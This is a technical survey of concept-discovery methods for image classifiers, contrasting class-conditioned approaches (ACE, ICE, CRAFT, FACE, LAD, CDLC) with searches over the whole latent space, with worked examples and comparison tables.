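# Concept discovery in image classifiers: searching one class at a time or the whole latent space

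## Concept directions, and the two ways to look for them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". To get from the picture to the scores, the network computes layers of numbers called activations, which show a person nothing recognisable when read directly. Concept discovery is the search for patterns in these activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as striped fur or sky. Most methods look for a direction, a vector in the space of activations along which the concept becomes more or less present.

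Researchers choose the images for such a search in two ways. Some collect images of one class and look for the concepts behind that class's score. Others use images of all kinds and look for whatever concepts the layer represents. Both groups use much the same mathematics, so it is easy to overlook how different their questions are.

### The classifier in two parts

Concept discovery starts by splitting a trained classifier at one layer. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)). The encoder h turns an image x into activations at that layer, and the head g turns those activations into class scores. Both parts stay fixed during discovery.

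In a convolutional network, the encoder outputs a block of numbers with height H, width W and depth D. Each of the H × W positions holds a vector of D numbers, called a patch embedding, which loosely represents one patch of the image, since in late layers it also contains information from well outside that patch. The latent space is the D-dimensional space that contains these vectors. ResNet18, a small standard network, has D = 512 at its last convolutional layer and a 7-by-7 grid for an image of the usual size, so one image yields 49 patch embeddings. Their average is the pooled activation, a single vector for the whole image.

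Cutting ResNet18 after its last convolutional layer leaves a head that only averages the patch embeddings and applies a linear layer. The logit (raw score) for class c is then w_c · x̄ + b_c, where x̄ is the average embedding, w_c is the class's weight vector and b_c is a constant. The gradient of this logit with respect to x̄ is w_c for every image. An earlier cut leaves further nonlinear layers in the head, so the gradient generally differs from image to image.

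A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because of this division, the probability of "zebra" can rise when the logit for "horse" falls, even if the logit for "zebra" stays the same. For this reason, the attribution tools in *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, use logits by default. The same reasoning applies to images.

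### Concepts as directions

If a classifier's last layer is linear, a concept can affect the scores there only by shifting activations along a vector to which the class weights respond. This is one reason to treat a concept as a direction rather than a single neuron or a curved region. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) recounts experimental evidence as well. Early work found that image patches of car doors, cat heads and human faces each maximally activate a different direction. Later experiments showed that a linear boundary separates the activations of different concepts better in layers closer to the output.

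The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces this form of the hypothesis to Elhage and colleagues in 2022. A related idea, superposition, is that a network can represent more concepts than its activation space has dimensions, provided that the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles to one another and few concepts are present at once.

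This is best treated as a working assumption. The survey notes that "feature" is hard to define, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists structures that no single direction captures, such as the circles that models form for days of the week and months. Good separation is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier may separate images with a concept from images without it even when there is no consistent direction along which one could add the concept.

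Still, the supervised work began with separation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get one for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the encoder, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector, v, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures per concept. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole H × W × D block of a convolutional layer into one long vector, whereas most later discovery methods work in the D-dimensional space of single patches or pooled activations.

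They then use v to measure how a class depends on the concept. For an image x, the sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes is the dot product of v and the gradient of the zebra logit at h(x), which gives the rate at which the logit rises as the activation moves slightly along v. Their summary score, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), is the fraction of zebra images for which this sensitivity is positive. Because any two sets of images produce some vector, they retrain against new random sets, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for zebras, as did red for fire engines.

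The weakness of this approach is that somebody must think of each concept and collect example pictures of it. Doumanoglou and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, stress that labelling is expensive when annotators must mark every pixel, and that a labelled set for one domain is of little use in another. The approach also misses concepts that nobody thought to test. Unsupervised discovery was developed to address these problems. The algorithm proposes directions from unlabelled activations, and people name them afterwards by looking at the patches that score highest or by checking each direction against an annotated dataset.

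### Reading a concept and writing it

A concept activation vector separates examples of a concept from other examples, but the TCAV score treats it as the direction in which the concept increases. These two directions can differ. The decoding direction is the one whose dot product with an activation measures how much of the concept is present. The encoding direction is the one along which activations move when the concept is added or removed.

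Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, give a two-dimensional case that shows the difference. Say that stripes add (1, 0) to an activation, and that something unrelated, grass perhaps, adds (1, 1). They call the unrelated part the distractor. A patch with one unit of stripes and three of grass then has the activation

(1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (4, 3).

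Multiplying by the encoding direction (1, 0) gives 4, which is too high because it includes the grass. Multiplying by (1, −1) gives 4 − 3 = 1, the right amount. This works for any amount of grass because (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1). So (1, −1) is the decoding direction, and it points 45 degrees away from the encoding direction.

Using the reading vector, (1, −1), to add stripes to the patch also changes the amount of grass. Adding it gives (5, 2), which is three units of stripes and two of grass. Adding (1, 0) instead gives (5, 3), which is two units of stripes and still three of grass.

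Confusing the encoding and decoding directions can reverse a conclusion about a class. Suppose that a logit equals minus the second coordinate, so its gradient is (0, −1). Stripes don't affect the second coordinate, so the class does not depend on them. The sensitivity along the encoding direction is therefore 0, but along the decoding direction it is 1 for every image, and a TCAV score computed with the decoding direction would be at its maximum.

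If the distractor in this example were (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), the decoding direction would have to change to (1, −2), while the encoding direction would stay at (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the weight vector of a linear model. A decoding direction therefore depends on what else is in the images, and changing the images can change it even if the network stays the same.

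One can estimate the encoding direction from data as cov[x, z] / var[z], where x is an activation and z is the value that the decoding direction reads from it. This is the average change in each coordinate of the activation when z increases by one. With yes-or-no labels in place of z, the estimate points along the difference between the mean activation with the concept and the mean without it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared this difference of means with classifier weights. They added their own concepts to the data, such as a timestamp on some photographs of melanoma, so that they could find the true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were. The weights, which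 are trained to separate the two groups, separated them better.

The formula holds only if the concept's amount does not rise and fall with the other contents of the patch. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) observe in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that real images easily break this condition, since a patch that belongs to a car does not belong to a tree.

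### Finding directions without labels

The unsupervised methods start from a matrix A with one activation vector per row, either patch embeddings or pooled activations. Fel and colleagues show that the common ones all choose U and V to minimize the squared error between UVᵀ and A. The k columns of V are the concept directions, which together form the dictionary. Each row of U holds the weights that combine these directions to approximate one activation. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

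Principal component analysis (PCA) takes activations with their mean subtracted and returns directions at right angles to one another, ordered from most to least variance. It is usually computed with singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the same directions on centred data. Without centring, the first SVD direction tends to point towards the mean. No other set of k directions reconstructs the activations with less error than the first k. However, the amount of a direction in an activation can be negative, and PCA cannot pick up a concept that is equally present everywhere, because such a concept has no variance. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which may hardly register if every picture shows a dog.

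Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) breaks non-negative activations down into non-negative directions and amounts. Because nothing can cancel, it builds each activation by adding parts, which people tend to find easy to interpret. The directions need not be orthogonal and have no particular order, and the user chooses how many there are beforehand. NMF cannot be used on some networks, such as EfficientNet, because their activation function can output negative values.

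Clustering, usually with k-means, divides the activations into a chosen number of clusters, k, and uses each cluster's centroid, the average of its activations, as a concept direction. Each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, so a patch of a red car has to count as either "red" or "car", unless "red car" has its own cluster.

Fel and colleagues compared these three methods on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 16,000 images per class. On the network ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. When they refitted each method on different subsets of the images, the directions moved by 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. PCA reconstructed activations most accurately, but its directions depended most on which images were sampled.

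A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that the researcher trains on the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives equations in which the autoencoder takes an activation a, computes z = σ(W_in a + b_in), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, and then rebuilds a as W_out z. The vector z usually has more entries than a, and training keeps all but a few of them at or near zero. Training produces a large dictionary, the columns of W_out, and a quick way to find how much of each column any new activation contains. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the technique to an aircraft classifier.

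Only the sparse autoencoder learns separate vectors for reading and writing, the two jobs described in the previous section. The rows of W_in are used for reading, so they are decoding directions, and the matching columns of W_out are used for writing, so they are encoding directions. Confusingly, the autoencoder's "encoder" holds the decoding directions. PCA uses one vector for both jobs, so it could never return the pair (1, 0) and (1, −1). NMF and k-means return encoding directions; NMF then finds the amounts by solving a small fitting problem, and k-means by looking up the nearest centroid.

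A low reconstruction error does not show which dictionary is right. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) stress that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes to a sparse autoencoder's size or starting point lead to very different dictionaries. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the images.

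### Where a class can enter

PCA, NMF, k-means and the standard sparse autoencoder are all defined without reference to classes. Any restriction to a class comes from how the researcher uses the algorithm. For example, the gallery in Poché and colleagues' library has concept explanations of text classifiers both across all classes and class by class.

A target class can enter a method at four points: the pool of images whose activations the method analyses, the objective it minimises, the ranking of the directions, and the explanation that someone draws from the finished dictionary. A protocol is class-conditioned if a target class determines any of the first three. It is class-agnostic if discovery runs over activations of all kinds of images and uses no target class. Using a target class only in the explanation does not make a protocol class-conditioned, because the explanation comes after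 discovery.

| Where the class enters | Example, with "zebra" as the class | What the class can change | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pool | NMF on patch embeddings from zebra photographs only | The directions themselves | Class-conditioned |
| Objective | Directions fitted on photographs of every kind, with a penalty when the reconstruction shifts the zebra logit | The directions themselves | Class-conditioned |
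| Ranking | PCA on photographs of every kind, with the directions then sorted by how strongly the zebra logit responds to them | Their order, and which of them survive a cut | Class-conditioned |
| Explanation afterwards | A finished dictionary, and a calculation of what each direction added to the zebra logit of one photograph | Nothing in the dictionary | Class-agnostic, if no class entered earlier |

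"Class-conditioned" therefore covers procedures with rather little in common. Restricting the pool to zebra images gives the algorithm different data, so a researcher can expect different directions. Gradient re-ranking only reorders the existing directions, using the gradient of the zebra logit. Sorting for "espresso" instead would leave the same set of directions, provided the researcher kept them all.

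Published methods often combine several rows. ACE, ICE and CRAFT, the best-known one-class methods, all extract directions from images of one class and then score each direction's importance for that class. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) explains that in ICE the user selects a class and supplies its images, and the method finally uses the class's weight vector to calculate how much each concept contributed to the logit. Because the procedure runs separately for each class, a network with a thousand classes ends up with a thousand dictionaries. Fel and colleagues note that the union of these dictionaries typically has more directions than the latent space has dimensions.

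Some methods are harder to classify. TCAV is known as a class-based test, though it learns its vector for stripes from pictures of striped things and random pictures, and uses the class "zebra" only to compute the score. A method can also use the head during the search without favouring any class. EDDP (Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs), from the 2025 paper by Doumanoglou and colleagues, is class-agnostic even though its objective includes a term that depends on the uncertainty of the head's predictions over all classes together.

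The choice between the two searches depends on what one wants to know. Searching one class at a time suits someone who wants to know what the network uses to recognize zebras, perhaps to explain a suspicious zebra prediction. Zebra images alone are not enough to establish this. Grass varies from one zebra photograph to the next, so it may well produce a direction whether or not it affects the zebra logit, which is why the one-class methods need importance scores. Searching the whole latent space suits someone who wants to know what a layer represents, including concepts that matter to many classes or to none. The results can still be used to study zebras later, with the approach in the fourth row of the table.

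Because earlier methods had tied their analyses to class labels, Doumanoglou and colleagues judged a direct performance comparison with EDDP "inapplicable" and compared it with plain PCA and NMF over the whole latent space instead. That judgement is more convincing for some rows than for others. Where a class only re-sorts the directions, a comparison needs little more than ignoring the order. It is harder where the class determined which images were used, because the dictionaries themselves differ and the evaluator has to choose which images to test them on.

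## Finding concepts for one class

To find out how a classifier recognises police vans, an analyst usually starts with pictures of police vans, cuts them into pieces, and runs the pieces through the encoder. The analyst then uses clustering or factorisation to reduce the activations to perhaps 10 or 25 directions, and computes a score that estimates how much each direction matters to the police van logit. Finally, the analyst looks at the pieces that activate each direction most strongly and decides what the direction stands for.

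Three methods established this pattern. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which clusters image segments. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which replaces the clustering with NMF. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applied NMF to crops and added a different importance score. Most later one-class methods follow the same procedure with one step changed.

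### Which pictures represent the class

The pictures used to find concepts for a class such as "police van" can be those that people labelled as police vans or those that the network classifies as police vans. ACE and ICE start from labelled pictures, and Ghorbani and colleagues found 50 per class sufficient. Labelled pictures include police vans that the network misclassifies. Selecting pictures by the network's predictions excludes these but includes the ambulances and minibuses that it misclassifies as police vans.

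The choice matters most to someone who wants to explain mistakes. Fel and colleagues illustrate CRAFT with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classified as "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts: dirt, which is common in shovel pictures, and ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow. Ordinary shovel pictures contain both, so a labelled pool could have supplied these concepts. A concept that occurs only in misclassified pictures cannot get a direction of its own unless the pool contains those pictures.

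*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses only images that the network classifies correctly, at least 1,000 per class. Because the network starts at 100% accuracy on these images, any wrong prediction from the reconstructed activations must come from the reconstruction. The drawback is that the method leaves out every image the network misclassifies.

### Cutting the pictures up

ACE divides each picture into segments, groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the segments range from whole objects to patches of texture. Fifty pictures give 7,250 segments. The network expects full-size images, so ACE enlarges each segment to that size without preserving its proportions. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that this distorts shapes, discards the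 scale of the object and adds noise from the filled-in background.

ICE avoids the problem by giving the network whole photographs and using the patch embeddings at the last convolutional layer as its pieces. However, the resulting concept maps are as coarse as the grid of patches, and their blocks may not follow the edges in the picture.

CRAFT takes square crops, enlarges each one and runs it through the network separately. Because the crops are square, they don't need filling in, though they still need resizing. Bhusal and colleagues do the same with crops 64 pixels wide, and average the patch embeddings of each crop to get one activation vector per crop.

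None of these ways of cutting up images depends on the class. Grobrügge and colleagues use a modern segmentation model and mask the unwanted pixels inside the network's convolutional layers. They point out that a user can supply images of one class or the whole training set.

### Reducing the activations to a few directions

ACE runs k-means on the pieces' activations and then discards the outliers of each cluster. Asphalt forms a cluster because it is visible in almost every picture of a police van. ACE drops grass that appears in only one picture because it doesn't form a cluster. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weakness is that nobody can tell how much information is lost with the discarded pieces. ACE offers no good way to reconstruct the activations from the clusters.

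NMF does offer a way back, because its concepts rebuild the activations. With one row of A for each piece, it chooses the amounts U and the concept directions V to minimise

½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖², subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With the directions (1, 0, 0) for stripes and (1, 2, 0) for grass, for instance, the activation (4, 2, 0) is three units of stripes and one of grass.

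The number of concepts, k, is kept small so that a person can look at all of them. Grobrügge and colleagues report that ICE uses 10 concepts and that ACE and CRAFT use 25, and they call these numbers arbitrary. Their own method sets k to the average number of segments per image.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the algorithm and the number of concepts, k, affect the predictions. Using ResNet50 networks, they fitted a separate dictionary of 5 to 50 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of 200 bird species, then ran the head on the reconstructed activations. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was clearly worst. All three did better with more concepts. With 30 or more, replacing the activations with their PCA or NMF reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues still recommend NMF because people understood its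 concepts better in their experiments. Another option is SVD followed by gradient re-ranking, which needs separate treatment because the ranking depends on the class.

### Scoring what matters to the class

Asphalt forms a good cluster for "police van" but hardly affects the logit. ACE detects this with the TCAV score described earlier. On an Inception-V3 network, it identified the tyres and the police logo as important, but not the asphalt. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training pictures of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them.

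They also tested the scores by altering images. On 1,000 validation images from 100 classes, the five most important concepts were enough to recover about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. In another experiment, they scattered pieces of a class's top four concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network still classified these images correctly more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the concepts matter, but a collage of zebra skin on a blank background is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it responds to real zebras.

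A TCAV score counts images, so a concept that raises the logit slightly in every picture beats one that raises it a great deal in most of them. ICE measures the size of the effect instead. At the last convolutional layer the head is linear, and the logit splits into a sum:

logit = Σᵢ (average amount of concept i) × (vᵢ · w) + (r · w) + b.

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, w is the class's weight vector, b is the constant and r is the average of what the reconstruction misses. Suppose a zebra picture has pooled activation (4, 2, 0.1), the two directions are those given earlier, and w = (2, −1, 10) with b = −1. The picture contains three units of stripes, which each add 2 to the logit, and one unit of grass, which adds 2 − 2 = 0. Stripes therefore contribute 6 and grass contributes nothing, although it is present. The reconstructed logit is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. The true logit is 6, because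 the reconstruction misses the 0.1 in the third coordinate, which has weight 10 and so adds 1.

The contributions in ICE are therefore exact for the reconstruction but only approximate for the network. Kůr and colleagues prove a more general version. If the head is linear apart from a constant and the concepts rebuild activations linearly, three common measures of a contribution are equal: adding the concept to an empty activation, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its amount by the gradient. The contributions also add up exactly to the reconstructed logit. With a nonlinear head, the three measures can differ, and the contributions may not add up to that logit.

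### Sobol indices

CRAFT uses a score that also works when concepts interact. It varies the amounts of all concepts at random, measures how much the output varies, and calculates each concept's share of that variance, called its Sobol index.

As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose there are only two concepts, stripes and grass. A coin toss switches each one on or off, and the zebra logit has the following values.

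| Stripes | Grass | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 2 |
| off | on | 0 |
| on | on | 6 |

The mean logit is 2, and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6. The logit averages 4 with stripes and 0 without them. These two averages have a variance of 4, so stripes alone explain 4/6 of the total variance. The logit averages 3 with grass and 1 without it, which gives a variance of 1, or 1/6 of the total. The remaining 1/6 comes from the interaction, since grass raises the logit only when stripes are present.

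CRAFT ranks concepts by the total Sobol index, which is a concept's own share plus the share of every interaction that involves it. Stripes get 4/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, and grass gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/6. The totals sum to more than one because both include the interaction. With 25 concepts there are over 33 million on-off combinations, so CRAFT estimates the totals from a sample chosen to cover the combinations evenly.

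Sobol indices are less useful for a logit at the last convolutional layer, where a linear head allows no interactions between concepts. If concept i contributes cᵢ to the logit of an image, and all concepts vary independently in the same way, its index is cᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. A contribution of −3 gets the same index as a contribution of 3, so the ranking doesn't show whether a concept supports the class or counts against it. ICE's contributions keep the sign. Sobol indices are more useful at earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear, or for outputs such as probabilities.

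### Showing the concepts and splitting them

The last step is to show people the pieces with the highest amounts of each concept. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether these pieces belong together by asking 30 participants to find the intruder in sets of six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants found it harder to name the concepts. When they described one in a single word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

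ICE can easily show where a concept appears in a picture because it computes concept amounts for every patch embedding. CRAFT computes only one set of amounts per crop, so it needs a finer way to locate concepts. It gets these amounts by solving an optimisation problem, which leaves no formula to differentiate directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how implicit differentiation finds the gradient from the conditions that the optimal amounts must satisfy. With that gradient, any standard method for highlighting the pixels important to a class score can highlight those important to a concept.

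CRAFT can also split a concept that looks like a mixture of several things. A late layer may merge patterns that were distinct in earlier layers, so CRAFT takes the crops that contain the most of the mixed concept and runs NMF again on their activations at an earlier layer. The new directions are sub-concepts of the original one, and the process can be repeated at a still earlier layer. Each round narrows the pool of crops, first to one class and then to one concept within that class.

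### Reconstructions that lose the prediction

In the zebra example, the reconstruction error was only 0.1, roughly 2% of the activation's length of about 4.5, yet it changed the logit by 1. NMF can produce such errors because it minimises the error in the activations and treats all coordinates alike, regardless of how the head uses them.

Kůr and colleagues show that the error in the output is at most L times the error in the activations, where L is the largest factor by which the head can amplify a change. For the zebra logit, L is the length of w, about 10.2, so an error of 0.1 in the activations can shift the logit by at most 1.02. The bound is useful only if L is small or the reconstruction is very accurate.

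Bhusal and colleagues found large losses in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from 25 concepts, and ran the network's head on the result. With CRAFT's concepts, only 40% of the train images kept their predicted label. In other classes, the label stayed the same but the probabilities changed considerably.

Their method, FACE, adds a penalty for this to the NMF objective:

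½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q).

Here p and q are the network's class probabilities for the original activations and for the reconstruction, and λ is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p log(p/q), which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If a reconstruction shifts the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23. Because the penalty depends on the head, the usual NMF update rules don't apply, so FACE uses gradient descent and resets any negative entry to zero after each step.

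They compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from the photograph collection COCO, and four hair and hat categories from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.220 for FACE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. ICE reconstructed the activations best, with a squared error of 0.296 against 0.497 for FACE, but it reconstructed the predictions worst. The advantage of FACE was larger on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where the divergences were 0.221 for FACE, 0.400 for CRAFT and 0.469 for ICE.

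It is less clear whether the penalty is responsible for this. Bhusal and colleagues write that a small weight, such as λ = 10⁻⁵, is enough to improve the explanations considerably. But when they varied λ on 10,000 ImageNet images, the divergence stayed at 0.302 from λ = 10⁻²⁵, which is effectively no penalty, to λ = 10⁻⁵. Larger weights made it worse, and it reached 0.476 at λ = 1. The starting point of the optimisation had a much larger effect. For the class "golf", the divergence was 0.09 when starting from an SVD-based estimate and 1.49 when starting from random numbers.

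Some results favour FACE's penalty. Replacing it with a squared error on the logits raised the divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315, which suggests that the penalty has some effect. On CelebA, with a much stronger penalty (λ = 10⁵), FACE had a divergence of 0.021 against CRAFT's 0.110. The penalty probably helps when there are only a few classes. A convincing test on ImageNet would run FACE and plain NMF from the same starting point with the same optimiser.

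Better agreement with the classifier head can also change which concepts rank highest. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the rabbit's head first, while FACE ranked the fur on the body first. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that FACE is closer to what the network uses, but they did not test whether people can interpret its concepts as easily as CRAFT's.

FACE fits a separate dictionary for each class, but its penalty compares the probabilities of all classes without singling out the one under study. Only the choice of images makes the dictionary specific to a class, so one could use the same objective on images from several classes.

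### Fixing the names first

The methods described so far find directions first and name them afterwards. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) introduces Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts with the names. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. LAD then estimates where each phrase applies using CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text. It draws a small red circle at each of 49 positions in the image and measures how well the circled image matches a text such as "a photo of pointy ears".

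Ordinary NMF solves for both U and V, but LAD sets U to these measurements and solves only for V, so each direction is tied to a phrase from the start. To explain a new picture, LAD keeps V fixed and calculates how much of each direction is present from the network's activations, without using CLIP.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. Bhusal and colleagues used the same type of network but only ten classes. Both teams score dictionaries by insertion and deletion, and higher scores are better on both. Insertion adds concepts to an empty activation in order of importance and records how fast accuracy recovers. Deletion removes them in the same order and records how far accuracy falls.

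| Method | Insertion, 10 classes (Bhusal and colleagues) | Deletion, 10 classes | Predictions kept, 500 classes (Akash and colleagues) | Insertion, 500 classes | Deletion, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | – | – | – |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | – | – | 100% | 0.973 | 0.902 |

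The column of kept predictions shows that CRAFT and ICE rarely lose the label on average over 500 classes, so the drop to 40% on trains looks unusual. But CRAFT also lost predictions on MobileNetV3-Large, a compact network, where it kept 83.9% and FACE kept only 85.6%, while LAD kept 99.9%. The two studies are not fully independent, since Bhusal is an author of both.

LAD does better on insertion and FACE does better on deletion. The same split appears on Places365, a dataset of scenes, where the deletion scores are 0.880 for LAD and 0.919 for FACE. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, even one nobody could name, whereas LAD is limited to its phrases.

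They also removed the phrases and let the algorithm learn U freely from the same activations. The network's predictions were preserved just as well, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language guides the search towards directions that matter to the classifier. The experiment shows that fixing U to CLIP's maps helps, but not that the words are responsible, because they did not test maps for the wrong phrases, such as a cat dictionary fitted with phrases for guitars.

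A concept's name describes what its direction was supposed to capture, which may not match what it did capture, so readers still have to look at the pictures. In pictures of skin lesions, concepts such as "fluid filled" highlighted the area around the edge of the lesion instead of the inside. LAD's deletion score on these pictures was 0.418, better than CRAFT's 0.366 but far below LAD's own 0.954 on photographs of the retina.

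LAD works on one class at a time, with a list of phrases and a factorisation specific to that class. Akash and colleagues say this avoids confusion between classes. Fitting takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE, but generating the phrases takes another 15 seconds and the CLIP maps about 6. The method did not transfer to a vision transformer, whose head uses a separate summary vector instead of the average of the patches. The reconstruction kept 98% of the predictions, but removing concepts from the patches barely affected the predictions, and the concept maps were diffuse.

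### Directions from counterfactual pairs

A zebra picture contains grass and sky as well as stripes, and one has to use the importance scores to separate them afterwards. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, try to keep such background out of the data from the start. They take a picture that the classifier does not assign to the target class and use an image generator to change it just enough that the classifier does. Subtracting the original from this altered picture, called a counterfactual, removes whatever the two share.

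The CDLC method encodes both pictures as vectors of 4,096 numbers, subtracts one from the other and scales the difference to length one. It repeats this for every training picture outside the target class, then clusters the differences by angle and takes the centre of each cluster as a direction. To find the concepts for melanoma, CDLC therefore starts from pictures that the network classifies as something else, whereas ACE starts from pictures of melanoma.

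The 4,096 numbers come from the image generator's encoder, not the classifier. CDLC's directions are therefore not concept directions in the classifier's latent space, and they are not directly comparable with those of ICE or CRAFT. Seeing what a direction does requires adding it to an encoded picture, turning the result back into an image and giving that image to the classifier.

Varshney and colleagues applied CDLC to a ResNet-50 classifier and 29,468 photographs of skin lesions covering eight diagnoses, and fitted each diagnosis separately. For the six directions they report, adding the direction to test pictures raised the probability of the target diagnosis in 70% to 85% of cases, counting even the smallest increase. A stricter measure is the share of pictures for which at least one of a diagnosis's directions raises the probability by a set minimum, for which they suggest 0.05. For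 the five squamous cell carcinoma directions, that share was 41%.

CDLC was compared only with an earlier method by the same group, which changes one coordinate at a time, and not with ACE, ICE or CRAFT. CDLC extracted directions in 15 minutes instead of 80, but both methods first need more than 40 hours to generate the pictures. For ordinary moles, the most common diagnosis, CDLC found no reliable directions, probably because so few training pictures of other diagnoses were left to turn into moles.

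### Near-duplicates

Even within one class, a method may return several similar directions. Varshney and colleagues measured this similarity with the average cosine between the directions for a diagnosis, which is 1 if they all coincide and 0 if they are all at right angles. The average was 0.68 for the eight melanoma directions. Using fewer clusters did not lower it, as four directions gave 0.69.

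Searching one class at a time almost inevitably produces duplicate concepts across classes. Police vans, ambulances and fire engines all have wheels, but separate runs of ACE, ICE, CRAFT or FACE cannot share one wheel direction. LAD removes phrases that are too similar, but only within each class's list, so two animals may each get a "long tail" with its own vector. At 25 concepts per class, a full set of ImageNet dictionaries contains 25,000 directions, far too many for anyone to check by eye.

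Duplicate concepts from separate runs will seldom be identical, because each run fits its version of a concept, such as a wheel, alongside different surroundings. This makes it hard to say whether two classes share a concept or merely have similar ones. In CDLC's results on skin lesions, for example, many directions added pink or violet tones whatever the diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues suggest that these tones could come from the image generator, from colour correlations that the classifier learned, or from colours that actually help with diagnosis. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

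One remedy is to merge the dictionaries afterwards. *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (2023), which builds a concept-based classifier without labelled concepts, runs ACE on every class and then applies k-means to the cluster centres from all classes. This can put wheels from different vehicles in one group. But the number of groups is again a guess, and if it is too low, k-means will also merge concepts that the separate runs had correctly kept apart. Any concept that ACE discarded as an outlier in every class will still be missing.

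## Finding concepts over the whole latent space

A search over the whole latent space gives a network one dictionary of directions instead of one per class, so different vehicle classes can share a direction for wheels. It also keeps the number of directions manageable. For a ResNet18 trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, Doumanoglou and colleagues used at most 512 in their 2025 paper on EDDP.

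The drawback is that class-agnostic methods can't use a logit to judge which directions matter, so they need another criterion for which of the infinitely many directions count as concepts. They differ most in this criterion.

### From a mixed pool to named directions

The search starts with a broad pool of images. EDDP usually uses Broden, a collection of about 63,000 images in which people have labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The classifier need not have been trained on these images. The algorithm receives only the images, and the labels are used later to name the directions it finds. Even a broad pool may contain too few examples of a rare concept for the algorithm to find a direction for it.

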